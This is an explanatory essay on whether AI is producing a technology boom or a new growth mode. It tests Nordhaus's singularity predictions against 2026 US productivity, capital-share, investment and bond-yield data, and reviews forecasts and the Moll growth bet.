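| Productivity growth rises | Rising productivity growth is what acceleration means | Negative |
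| The capital share rises | Machines do more of the work, so their owners receive more of the income | Positive, but about 100 years away |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | Improving machines pile up more quickly than output grows | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Computers and software improve fastest and take over from other equipment | Positive, but more than 100 years away |
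| Productivity grows quickly outside information technology | Improvements in computers that statisticians miss show up in the industries that use them | Negative |

On the first test, Nordhaus could not reliably distinguish the elasticity from one. For information capital alone, the elasticity seemed to be above one, meaning that it replaced other inputs more easily, but the elasticity for computing equipment may have fallen below one after 2000.

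The productivity data were clearer. Total factor productivity growth rose from the late nineteenth century, peaked in the 1950s and was only 1.0 percent a year from 2000 to 2014. Even if it had sped up again, that would have been weak evidence of a singularity, because productivity can grow faster for many other reasons.

The capital share was the result most favorable to acceleration. It had risen by about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1990 and by nearly 0.5 points a year since 2000. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when the capital share passes 80 percent. At the post-2000 rate, the United States would reach that share in about 2100, give or take 20 years. Nordhaus warns that nobody fully understands the rise and that housing or data errors may account for some of it.

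Capital per unit of output had fallen slowly since 1960. Information capital had grown relative to output, but it was too small a part of total capital to reverse the decline. Its share of total capital was rising, mainly because of software and other intellectual property, while the share of computers and similar equipment had recently fallen.

The sixth test addresses the objection that official statistics miss what Silicon Valley produces. Suppose a delivery company buys a computer twice as good as the statistics indicate. The company then delivers more parcels than its recorded inputs can explain, so its measured total factor productivity rises. The gain still appears in the statistics, but under delivery instead of computer manufacturing. Nordhaus found no broad rise in productivity of this kind up to 2014. The test cannot detect errors in goods that people use directly, such as phones,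 and he accepts that statisticians underestimate some of those.

He also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards the goods that improve fastest. Across 89 categories of US spending since 1929, those with rapidly falling prices tended to lose a little of their share, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Digital goods and services as a group gained share as their prices fell, but the individual categories showed no consistent pattern.

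### The published version and Hanson's comment

Nordhaus published the study in a journal in 2021 with its conclusion unchanged. In the introduction, which an investment blog reprinted in *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), he calls the conclusion "tentative" but says the tests can give early warning of a singularity. The published version also tests whether capital is becoming much cheaper and whether wage growth is accelerating. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, capital other than computers was getting cheaper only slowly, and wage growth was slowing. One participant counts seven tests, of which five fail and two point to a singularity more than a century away.

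Hanson commented on the first version of Nordhaus's study in a blog post, *Failed Singularity Model*. He notes that the data contradict four of Nordhaus's six predictions and that the best estimates put the elasticity of substitution below one. He calls the study a good standard for future work, but says that many other models of a singularity are possible and asks whether anyone can find a simple one that fits the data better.

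The failed predictions are evidence against the claim that the economy was already heading for an explosion, as in Nordhaus's simulation, but they are much weaker evidence against the idea that AI could raise the elasticity later. The 100-year estimates have a similar weakness, because extending a trend in a straight line assumes that nothing will accelerate, which is the point in dispute. The tests would give early warning of a gradual change, but perhaps very little warning of the sudden jump that Hanson's own work on growth modes describes.

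### The tests in late 2026

Productivity growth has recovered from its weakness in the 2010s. The table shows growth in output per hour in US nonfarm businesses. The figures for longer periods come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the latest yearly figure from its *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, and the latest quarterly figure from Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

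| Period | Growth, percent a year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to mid-2026 | 2.1 |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5 |
| Late 2019 to mid-2026 | 2.1 |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone, at an annual rate | 3.6 |

Productivity growth has only returned to its long-run average, and it has not sped up as AI has spread. In the business sector including farms, it slowed from 3.0 percent in 2024 to 2.2 percent in 2025. The strong third quarter of 2026 means little by itself, because quarterly figures are erratic and statisticians revise them. In September, the official figure for the second quarter was 1.4 percent. By November it was 2.1 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026).

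Output per hour is only indirect evidence of better technology. The San Francisco Fed publishes a quarterly estimate of total factor productivity that corrects for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. A lasting rise in that series would be better evidence that Nordhaus's second test had been met than a rise in output per hour.

The capital share has kept rising. Workers received 52.8 percent of nonfarm business output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Nordhaus counts all other income as capital's, which puts the capital share at 47.2 percent. His projection implies about 45 percent by 2026, so the share is slightly higher than he projected, although data revisions make the comparison rough. At the rate of increase in his projection, the share would still not reach 80 percent until the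 2090s.

Much of the latest rise in the capital share comes from inflation. In the year to mid-2026, the prices that businesses charged rose by 4.7 percent, while their labour cost per unit of output rose by only 1.4 percent. At those rates, if workers received $54.50 from the sale of a $100 product in 2025, a year later they received about $55.30 from the same product, which then sold for $104.70. Their share fell from 54.5 to 52.8 percent without machines replacing any workers. If the capital share kept rising by 1.7 points a year, it would reach 80 percent in about 2045 instead of the 2090s. The projected date is not much use as a forecast because one year of inflation can move it by half a century.

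Wages also don't match Nordhaus's model, in which wage growth accelerates even as labour's share of income shrinks. After inflation, hourly pay fell by 0.1 percent over the year to mid-2026.

Information capital still passes its test. Intellectual property, such as software and research, has been the largest part of US business investment since 2020, according to S&P Global's *data center investment moves macro needle*. Spending on data centre construction has almost quadrupled since 2021, and spending on information equipment has grown faster than spending on other equipment. But construction of all other business structures has been flat. The boom may therefore change the mix of capital without much changing the total amount of capital per unit of output, which the fourth test measures.

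The boom also weakly suggests that the elasticity of substitution is above one. Jones and Tonetti infer a low elasticity from the falling share of business income that went to computing equipment. But firms are now spending much more on computing even as each unit gets cheaper, which is what an elasticity above one would produce. Much of this spending anticipates future demand, however, and whether the equipment was worth buying can only be judged from the income it later earns.

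Other industries still show little sign of hidden gains. Manufacturing productivity has grown by only 0.5 percent a year since late 2019, and Newsroom America reports that it grew at an annual rate of 0.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. These figures measure output per hour rather than total factor productivity, but a large unrecorded improvement in AI should raise both.

The results look much as they did a decade ago. Capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital are still rising, and the other signs remain negative or unclear.

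### Investment, adoption and jobs

Federal Reserve staff reached a similar conclusion from a wider range of evidence. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI has had a large effect on investment, a noticeable effect on some prices and only a small effect on jobs and productivity. The staff judge that the recent pickup in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI could have caused it. They published the paper on 12 November 2026 but did most of the analysis in June, so it largely misses the AI systems released since then.

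They expect AI to eventually have large and lasting effects on productivity, but they don't estimate the size or timing. Their evidence is compatible with both views of AI, since neither implies large effects on output this early.

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), another Federal Reserve study, describes the United States in mid-2026 as in a "buildout phase", when investment has surged but broad effects on productivity and jobs have not yet appeared.

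Many businesses have started using AI without yet relying on it much. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. AI was in active use at 69 percent of their firms, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said it had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years.

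The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year. They expected output to rise by 0.8 percent and employment to fall by 0.7 percent, so about half of the productivity gain would come from having fewer workers. Employees instead expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent. Even if the executives' guesses are right, the result would be a modest boom.

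Use among workers shows the same pattern. The San Francisco Fed's *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* reports that 37 percent of US workers used generative AI in August 2025. A year later, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found some use in a wide range of occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers used it. People doing very similar work differed greatly in whether they used AI at all. Adoption therefore has a lot of room to grow, even if AI stops improving.

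Prices have risen where demand from data centres exceeds supply. Carollo and colleagues report higher prices for memory chips and software, and find the effects large enough to raise overall inflation. Part of the increase in software prices may reflect new AI features. Soto and colleagues track memory prices through South Korean exports, because Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix supply about 70 percent of the most common kind of memory chip. Meanwhile, the price of a given amount of computing on graphics chips has fallen steeply. Nordhaus's model requires capital to keep getting cheaper, so a lasting shortage of memory or other components would slow any acceleration.

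The evidence on jobs is mixed. Carollo and colleagues find some effect on people early in their careers and on a few narrow occupations. Soto and colleagues cite research in which AI affects young workers mainly because firms hire fewer of them, not because they dismiss more. But in a working paper by Tina Highfill and Jon Samuels, described in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Early Estimates of AI's Economic Impact*, AI is associated with a shift towards younger, less educated workers, along with higher productivity and less use of labour. Their main model uses industry-level data and takes 2022 as the year when AI began to matter. When they assume a different date, the results are weaker, although AI still appears to save labour.

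### Signs of a boom and signs of a new growth mode

The table compares what the two views predict. The last column marks whether a sign can tell them apart.

| Sign | Technology boom | New growth mode | Latest US reading | Other possible causes | Tells them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in AI surges | Yes, then it falls back | Yes, and it keeps growing | Data-centre construction almost four times its 2021 level | Cheap finance, excessive optimism | No |
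| Productivity grows faster for about a decade | Yes | Yes | 2.1 percent a year since late 2019, up from 1.5 percent | Recovery from a weak decade, changes after the pandemic | No |
| Industries that can use AI most pull ahead | Yes | Yes, at first | They grow faster, but their lead has not clearly widened | Trends that began before AI | No |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Yes, up to a point | Yes, towards 100 percent | Still gaining share of investment | A shift to software that began before AI | Only at very high levels |
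| Capital share rises | Perhaps, for a time | Yes, towards 100 percent | 47.2 percent, a record | Inflation, less competition between firms | Only at very high levels |
| Capital grows faster than output | For a time | Yes, at an increasing rate | Nearly constant ratio in Nordhaus's latest data | Recessions, which reduce output | Only if it lasts for decades |
| Growth stays high or keeps accelerating after adoption levels off | No | Yes | Too early, since adoption is still rising | Another new technology | Yes |
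| More machines raise output almost in proportion, without more workers | No | Yes | No sign of it in the whole economy | Unrecorded improvements in technology | Yes |

A surge in AI investment is the most visible sign, but one of the least useful for telling a boom from a new growth mode. Firms also invested heavily in computers in the late 1990s, but the surge in productivity growth at that time lasted less than a decade. A fall in AI investment would not rule out a new growth mode, because it could follow from a financial crisis or from firms having built enough data centres for the moment.

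A productivity gap between industries is easier to misread. Soto and colleagues compare industries that can use AI heavily, such as information and finance, with those that can use it less, such as construction and transport. Productivity grows faster in the first group, but each group has kept roughly to its own trend. Soto and colleagues would treat a widening gap as early evidence that AI is raising productivity, but it would not show whether the gain will last, since electricity and computers also helped some industries before others. In a new growth mode, the gap might close again as AI spread to the remaining industries.

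What happens after adoption levels off is much more informative, because a boom then fades and a new growth mode does not.

The share of firms that use AI is a poor measure of adoption because it counts light and heavy users alike. The share of work that firms hand over to AI is a better measure, but it may keep rising for decades if each new generation of AI can do tasks that the last one could not. Economists might get an earlier answer from software development, where adoption is furthest ahead. If productivity there kept accelerating after AI was doing most of the work, that would be evidence against an ordinary boom, although software is far easier to automate than most industries.

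The last sign in the table is also easy to misread, because ordinary tools raise output per worker too. Since late 2019, US nonfarm business output has grown by 2.5 percent a year and hours worked by 0.4 percent. The relevant measure is how much output rises when firms add machines while technology and hours worked stay the same. With a capital share of 47 percent, standard growth accounting implies that 10 percent more capital raises output by about 4.7 percent. If machines could do everything workers do, the same increase would raise output by about 10 percent.

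Economists usually infer how strongly output responds to added capital from the capital share, but Nordhaus points out that the two match only if markets are competitive. If firms gain the power to charge higher prices, profits and the capital share rise even though an extra machine adds no more to output than before. This is a real concern because profits per unit of output at US nonfinancial companies rose 17.8 percent in the year to mid-2026. A more direct test is to compare industries or regions with shrinking workforces to those with growing ones. If those with shrinking workforces added AI and robots and grew as fast as the others, machines would be replacing the missing workers.

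### What GDP does and doesn't count

AI's clearest contribution to GDP so far is investment, but it is easy to exaggerate. US accounts have no separate line for AI. The Richmond Fed reports that economists at the St. Louis Fed instead add up four categories: information equipment, software, research and development, and data centre construction. All four include spending unrelated to AI, such as ordinary office computers. Another method extends the pre-2023 trend and attributes any spending above it to AI. Soto and colleagues warn that this method becomes less reliable over time, as other changes push spending away from the old trend.

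Imports are a larger complication. Suppose a company builds a US data centre for $10 billion, including $6 billion for servers from abroad. Investment rises by $10 billion, but imports, which statisticians subtract when calculating GDP, rise by $6 billion, so US output rises by only $4 billion. Soto and colleagues estimate that AI-related spending contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 to early 2026, but that imports cancelled much of the gain in quarters when they rose sharply. Claims that AI investment accounts for most of US growth often leave out this subtraction. Building a data centre is also different from using it productively. If construction continued at the same high level, it would stop adding to growth.

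GDP also misses much of the benefit of free services. Suppose somebody used to pay an accountant $300 to prepare a tax return and now uses a free chatbot. They have the same return and an extra $300, but GDP no longer counts the preparation of the return. The problem is smaller when a business makes the same switch, because the saving shows up in its profits or in what it sells. GDP could therefore miss a modest gain for consumers, but it could hardly miss explosive growth, which would also bring far more houses, cars and medical care.

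Changes in price and quality create a similar problem in services, where statisticians often estimate output from revenue. Suppose a law firm writes 100 contracts a month for $1,000 each. AI lets it write 200, and competition cuts the price to $500. Revenue is still $100,000, so statisticians who miss the fall in price will find no change in output, when it has in fact doubled. The problem matters more for AI than it did for steam, because much of what AI produces is advice, text and software, whose quality is hard to compare from one year to the next.

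AI's effects are also harder to locate when firms rent it. If a bank pays for an AI service, the accounts record the service as a purchase by the bank and the computers as a technology company's capital. The gain may appear in banking, in technology or in neither. Soto and colleagues add that economists may attribute some of the gain to more capital when it comes from better technology, or the reverse. Nordhaus's tests depend on that distinction because several measure capital directly.

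The productivity J-curve could mislead economists in both directions. AI may already be raising productivity more than the figures suggest, because they leave out most of the work of reorganising firms. But a surge in measured productivity in the 2030s might partly reflect work that firms are doing now, and economists could mistake it for the start of an acceleration.

### How many years of data it takes

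Even with perfect statistics, economists would need time to detect a change in trend, because productivity growth varies from year to year for reasons unrelated to technology. Suppose this variation is random, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. After n years, the standard error of average growth is 1.5 divided by the square root of n. Economists usually accept that growth has changed when the average differs from the old trend by at least two standard errors. The table shows how long that takes if they know the old trend exactly.

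| Permanent rise in growth | Years for a 50 percent chance of detecting it | Years for an 80 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 36 | 73 |
| 1 point | 9 | 18 |
| 2 points | 3 | 5 |
| 3 points | 1 | 2 |

By this standard, the rise in US productivity growth since 2019 could easily be chance. The rise is 0.6 points, and the standard error over those six and a half years is about the same. A permanent rise from 2 to 3 percent would probably take 10 to 20 years to confirm, about as long as a technology boom lasts, while growth of 15 percent would be obvious within a year.

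Accelerating growth is harder to detect than faster growth. If the growth rate rose by 0.1 percentage points every year, economists would have an even chance of detecting higher growth after about 15 years, but would need about 22 years to detect that the rate was still rising. By then, growth would be more than two points above its old trend. Comparing many industries can shorten the wait by adding observations for each year, as in Highfill and Samuels's study. But such comparisons measure how much AI helps some industries relative to others, so they can miss a gain that all industries share.

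## Market prices, forecasts and bets

Growth statistics could take decades to show a new growth mode, but people who expect one have reasons to act before it arrives. They may save less, buy different shares or offer to bet on it. Prices and forecasts are therefore evidence of what people expect, although those expectations can be wrong and prices also move for other reasons.

### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

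Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that long-term real interest rates should rise if investors expect AI to transform the economy. A real interest rate is what a lender earns above inflation. People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them later than it does now. If everybody tries to save less and borrow more, interest rates rise until enough people are willing to lend.

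Economists call the usual formula the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + γg

r is the real interest rate, and g is the expected yearly growth of consumption per person. ρ (rho) measures impatience, or how much people prefer a dollar now to a dollar next year when they are equally rich in both. γ (gamma) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. When someone becomes twice as rich, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1, and a quarter as much if γ is 2. The table sets ρ at 1 percent.

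| γ | Real rate if expected growth is 2 percent | Real rate if expected growth is 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 6% |
| 1 | 3% | 11% |
| 2 | 5% | 21% |

A bond that pays $100 after inflation in 30 years costs about $41 at a real interest rate of 3 percent and about $4 at 11 percent. Investors who foresaw a rise that large could get very rich by borrowing such bonds, selling them and later buying them back for about a tenth of the price.

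Expecting human extinction has the same effect, since people have no reason to save if nobody will be alive to use the savings. In the formula, a 3 percent chance of extinction each year adds about 3 percentage points to the real interest rate. High rates could therefore mean that investors expect either wealth or extinction from AI.

It also matters how likely investors think the change is and when they expect it. Suppose γ is 1, growth stays at 2 percent for ten years, and investors see some chance that it then jumps to 10 percent.

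| Chance of the jump | 10-year real yield | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10 percent | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| 50 percent | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 100 percent | 3.0% | 8.3% |

A 10 percent chance of explosive growth raises the 30-year yield by only 0.3 points, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary movement in the bond market. Interest rates are stronger evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth than that they have ruled it out.

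### Evidence and objections

Chow and his co-authors tested the link between growth and interest rates with inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. When real yields were higher, growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years tended to be faster. They found a similar link when they used inflation forecasts from 89 countries, and when they used new patents as a source of good news about growth. They focus on long-term rates because high interest rates can slow growth over a few years.

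This evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of data points. Even the British bonds, the oldest of the four, go back only to 1985, so they don't cover two separate 20-year periods. None of the four countries came close to sustained 10 percent growth, so nobody knows whether the relationship would hold at that rate.

The argument first appeared in *AGI and the EMH*, a forum post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors can know.) Real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low at the time, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly underestimating it. The second possibility limits the method, because interest rates measure what investors believe, and investors have no special knowledge of AI.

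Another objection is that economic growth may not make the people who buy bonds richer. Suppose output grows by 10 percent a year, but a worker expects AI to cut her own income by 2 percent a year. With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, she would be willing to save even at a real rate of minus 1 percent. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a study by Caleb Maresca that models this kind of inequality. In his model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 to over 20 percent.

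Demand for safe assets could keep rates down for other reasons. If the gains from AI go mostly to rich households, which save a large part of their income, some of those savings may go into government bonds. People also save more when they are less sure about the future.

### What happens when new models come out

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examine US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors had expected each better model to bring faster growth, yields should have risen. Instead, long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

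The falls were concentrated around releases that seemed to be good news about AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi identified these releases by checking whether the median date for general AI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, moved earlier or later.

In a simple version of the theory with γ at 2, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by 0.098 percentage points. If the effects on growth were permanent, the 30 releases together would have lowered expected growth by about 1.5 percentage points. That is hard to believe, since AI raises growth in most published forecasts. More plausible explanations are inequality, demand for safe assets, and the possibility that AI could improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi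 can't tell which explanation is right, but they conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously.

Daniel Björkegren finds that yields fall after the release of closed models but rise after the release of models that anyone can download. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains more widely, but other differences between the releases might also explain the pattern.

Estimates of the natural rate, the short-term real interest rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, have risen by about one percentage point in the United States since 2020. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) tested whether AI was responsible by adding up the changes in four such estimates over the three days around each major model release. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in those windows,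 so the rise must have happened on other days. News about government deficits explains only about a fifth of it. The results don't support the claim that AI progress has raised interest rates, though the method would miss expectations that build up gradually between releases.

Central bankers disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr expects AI to raise the natural rate of interest by increasing investment and reducing saving. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, argues that AI will hold down inflation by lowering costs, which would let the Fed keep interest rates lower.

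### Real yields in late 2026

U.S. real yields have risen a lot this year. The yield on 10-year inflation-protected bonds averaged 2.18 percent in June and 2.78 percent in October (FRED, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*, 2026), and reached 2.91 percent on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). The 30-year real yield was about 2.95 percent on 24 September, after mostly staying below 2 percent since 2010 (Kotok, *The Scott Bessent Trade*, 2026).

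AI may be raising bond yields without anyone expecting faster growth. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reports that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. The US government was borrowing about 6 percent of GDP at the same time. Lenders can demand higher yields when many borrowers compete for their money, even if the data centres turn out to be a waste. In Yasmin (2026), *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, a strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank offers a more hopeful explanation, that investors may expect a productivity boom. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to an inflation shock.

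When γ is 1, the Ramsey rule gives a yield of about 3 percent for ordinary growth of 2 percent. But the rule is a poor guide to the level of interest rates, since by the same calculation the yields of the 2010s implied growth below 1 percent.

The difference between the two bonds' yields is more useful, because investors who expected growth to accelerate after ten years would demand a much higher yield on the 30-year bond. In September, the 30-year bond yielded about 0.3 percentage points more than the 10-year bond's average for that month. A 10 percent chance of 10 percent growth would produce that gap, but so could the extra yield that investors often demand for holding longer bonds.

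Treating high real yields as a forecast of fast growth would also have been a mistake in the past. The Treasury sold a 30-year inflation-protected bond at a real yield of 3.465 percent in October 2001, and US productivity growth slowed a few years later.

### AI share prices

The price of a share depends on the profits that investors expect and on the return they require. If profits grow steadily, the relationship is:

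share price = next year's profit ÷ (required return − growth of profits)

With a required return of 7 percent and profit growth of 2 percent, a share costs 20 times next year's profit. Suppose AI raises the growth of both profits and the economy to 3 percent. Interest rates should rise too. If γ is 1, the required return rises to 8 percent and the share still costs 20 times profit. If γ is 2, it costs about 17 times profit, and if γ is 0.5, about 22 times. Faster growth can therefore raise share prices, lower them or leave them unchanged, which is one reason why Chow and his co-authors prefer to look at interest rates. Fear of extinction would lower share prices but raise interest rates.

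The share prices of AI companies also reflect how the gains are divided. If an AI company takes $50 billion a year in sales from older software companies, its share price may soar even if the economy produces nothing more. High profits for a few firms are compatible with either view of AI, and so are low profits, since fierce competition could pass most of the gains on to customers.

In the autumn of 2026, AI shares fell sharply. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5 percent on 5 November, leaving it about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) describes investors as worried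 about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

Only the worry about returns has much to do with how useful AI is, and it also depends on what companies paid for their equipment. Higher interest rates could explain the rest of the fall. In the example above, raising the required return by 0.7 percentage points cuts the share price by 12 percent with no change in expected profits. The 10-year real yield rose by about that much between June and December, but most of the rise came before November, so it cannot explain the timing of the fall.

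The dot-com crash is a reason not to read too much into such a fall. The crash began in 2000, but the period when computing contributed most to US productivity growth lasted until 2004. Investors had overpaid for a technology that was raising growth, though only for a time.

### Surveys of economists and AI experts

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* is the most detailed recent survey of what people expect. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, it covered 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Every group's median forecast for US growth in 2030 was 2.5 percent, well above the 1.7 percent that government agencies and private forecasters usually expect in the long run.

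Many forecasters could take explosive growth seriously without it showing in the median forecast. Someone who sees an 85 percent chance of 2.4 percent growth and a 15 percent chance of 15 percent growth would give 2.4 percent as a median, although the probability-weighted average is 4.3 percent.

The survey also asked what would happen if AI surpassed people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that case, the experts expected growth of 3.5 percent by 2050 and about 10 million fewer jobs, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Growth that was still a percentage point higher 20 years after such AI arrived would have outlasted most technology booms. But 3.5 percent is far below what models of full automation predict, so much of the disagreement must be about what capable AI does to the economy rather than how soon it arrives.

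Economists and AI researchers have also disagreed about timing. Chow and his co-authors cite a survey by Korinek and others in which the median AI researcher expected human-level machine intelligence before 2050 and the median economist expected it after 2070. The answers changed with the wording of the question, and AI has advanced so much since the survey that neither date is a good guide to what the groups think now.

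Wording affected the results of a 2023 survey of European economists even more. When asked how AI would affect global growth over the next decade, 64 percent chose the answer that it would raise growth to between 4 and 6 percent, and 36 percent chose no change. Many of those who chose the increase added that they expected a smaller one.

### Why published forecasts differ so much

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025, most of them for roughly the next ten years. Using the midpoint of each range, the median forecast is that AI will add about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth, and the mean is about 4. Twelve forecasts are below 3 points, and the other two are for growth of 18 and 30 percent.

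| Forecast | Points a year, as Cunningham lists them | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | 0.15 | Firms eventually automate 23 percent of exposed tasks |
| OECD, 2025 | 0.4–1.3 | Gains vary with each country's industries and speed of adoption |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 | AI takes over up to a quarter of current work, with no robots |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023 | 2.8 | An 18 percent level effect over ten years, plus 1 point of lasting growth |
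| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | 18 | AI can do all work within 20 years |
| GATE, 2025 | 30 | Huge investment in computing automates most tasks within two decades |

The gap between the forecasts comes from the kind of model used. The low forecasts mostly estimate savings on today's tasks, so in them AI raises the level of GDP without permanently raising its growth rate. In Penn Wharton's forecast, AI raises GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 but by only 3.7 percent by 2075. The two highest forecasts are from models in which machines can replace nearly all labour. Few researchers have modelled the middle case, in which AI does most work but people remain necessary for some of it, though Moll and Imas's later baseline, with growth of 4 to 5 percent, is one example.

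The 14 forecasts are not independent of one another. The European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund adapted Acemoglu's method to Europe. The Bank for International Settlements assumed that productivity growth would rise by 1.5 percentage points, partly because Goldman Sachs had estimated it, and calculated the effects. The forecasts are also for different quantities, some for total factor productivity and others for labour productivity or GDP.

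A model's result may differ from its author's own forecast. Ege Erdil, the lead author of GATE, does not expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

### The Moll bet

People who bet on growth have to choose a number and a date. In August 2026, Benjamin Moll publicised the terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked a total of $60,000 that, by the end of 2033, US output per person would grow by at least 15 percent within a single year. Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it would not.

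Only growth above the previous peak counts, so a recovery from a recession doesn't qualify. If output per person fell from 100 to 90 and then rose to 104, it would have grown by almost 16 percent, but only the 4 percent above its previous peak would count. AI systems don't count as people, even if official statistics one day include them in the population.

At odds of 4 to 1, the fast-growth side breaks even if the chance of winning is 20 percent. That figure is only a rough guide to what the five men believe. The fast-growth side might want a better chance than that before betting, because an extra dollar will probably matter less if growth has made everybody richer. (MacAskill's winnings would go to charity.) Five volunteers also don't represent investors or economists in general.

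The bet tests for explosive growth, although its threshold is half the usual 30 percent. It cannot test for a smaller but lasting acceleration. If growth rose permanently from 2 to 5 percent in 2027, Moll's side would still win, even though output per person would rise about 41 percent over seven years instead of 15 percent.

| Growth of US output per person | Winner | What happened to growth |
|---|---|---|
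| 2 percent throughout | Moll's side | Nothing changed |
| 5 percent from 2027 onwards | Moll's side | A lasting rise |
| 15 percent in 2031, then 2 percent again | MacAskill's side | A large level effect |
| 2 percent until 2035, then 15 percent onwards | Moll's side | A lasting rise, but too late |

An earlier bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, described in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, has the same limitation. It runs until 2043 but requires world output or energy use to exceed its previous peak by 30 percent in a single year.

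A bet on average growth would be more informative. If yearly growth varies randomly by about 1.5 points, as in the earlier calculation, a bet on whether it averages more than 3.5 percent from 2027 to 2036 would almost always distinguish an underlying rate of 5 percent from one of 2 percent. The same people would have to bet again on the following decade to find out whether the higher rate was more than a ten-year boom.
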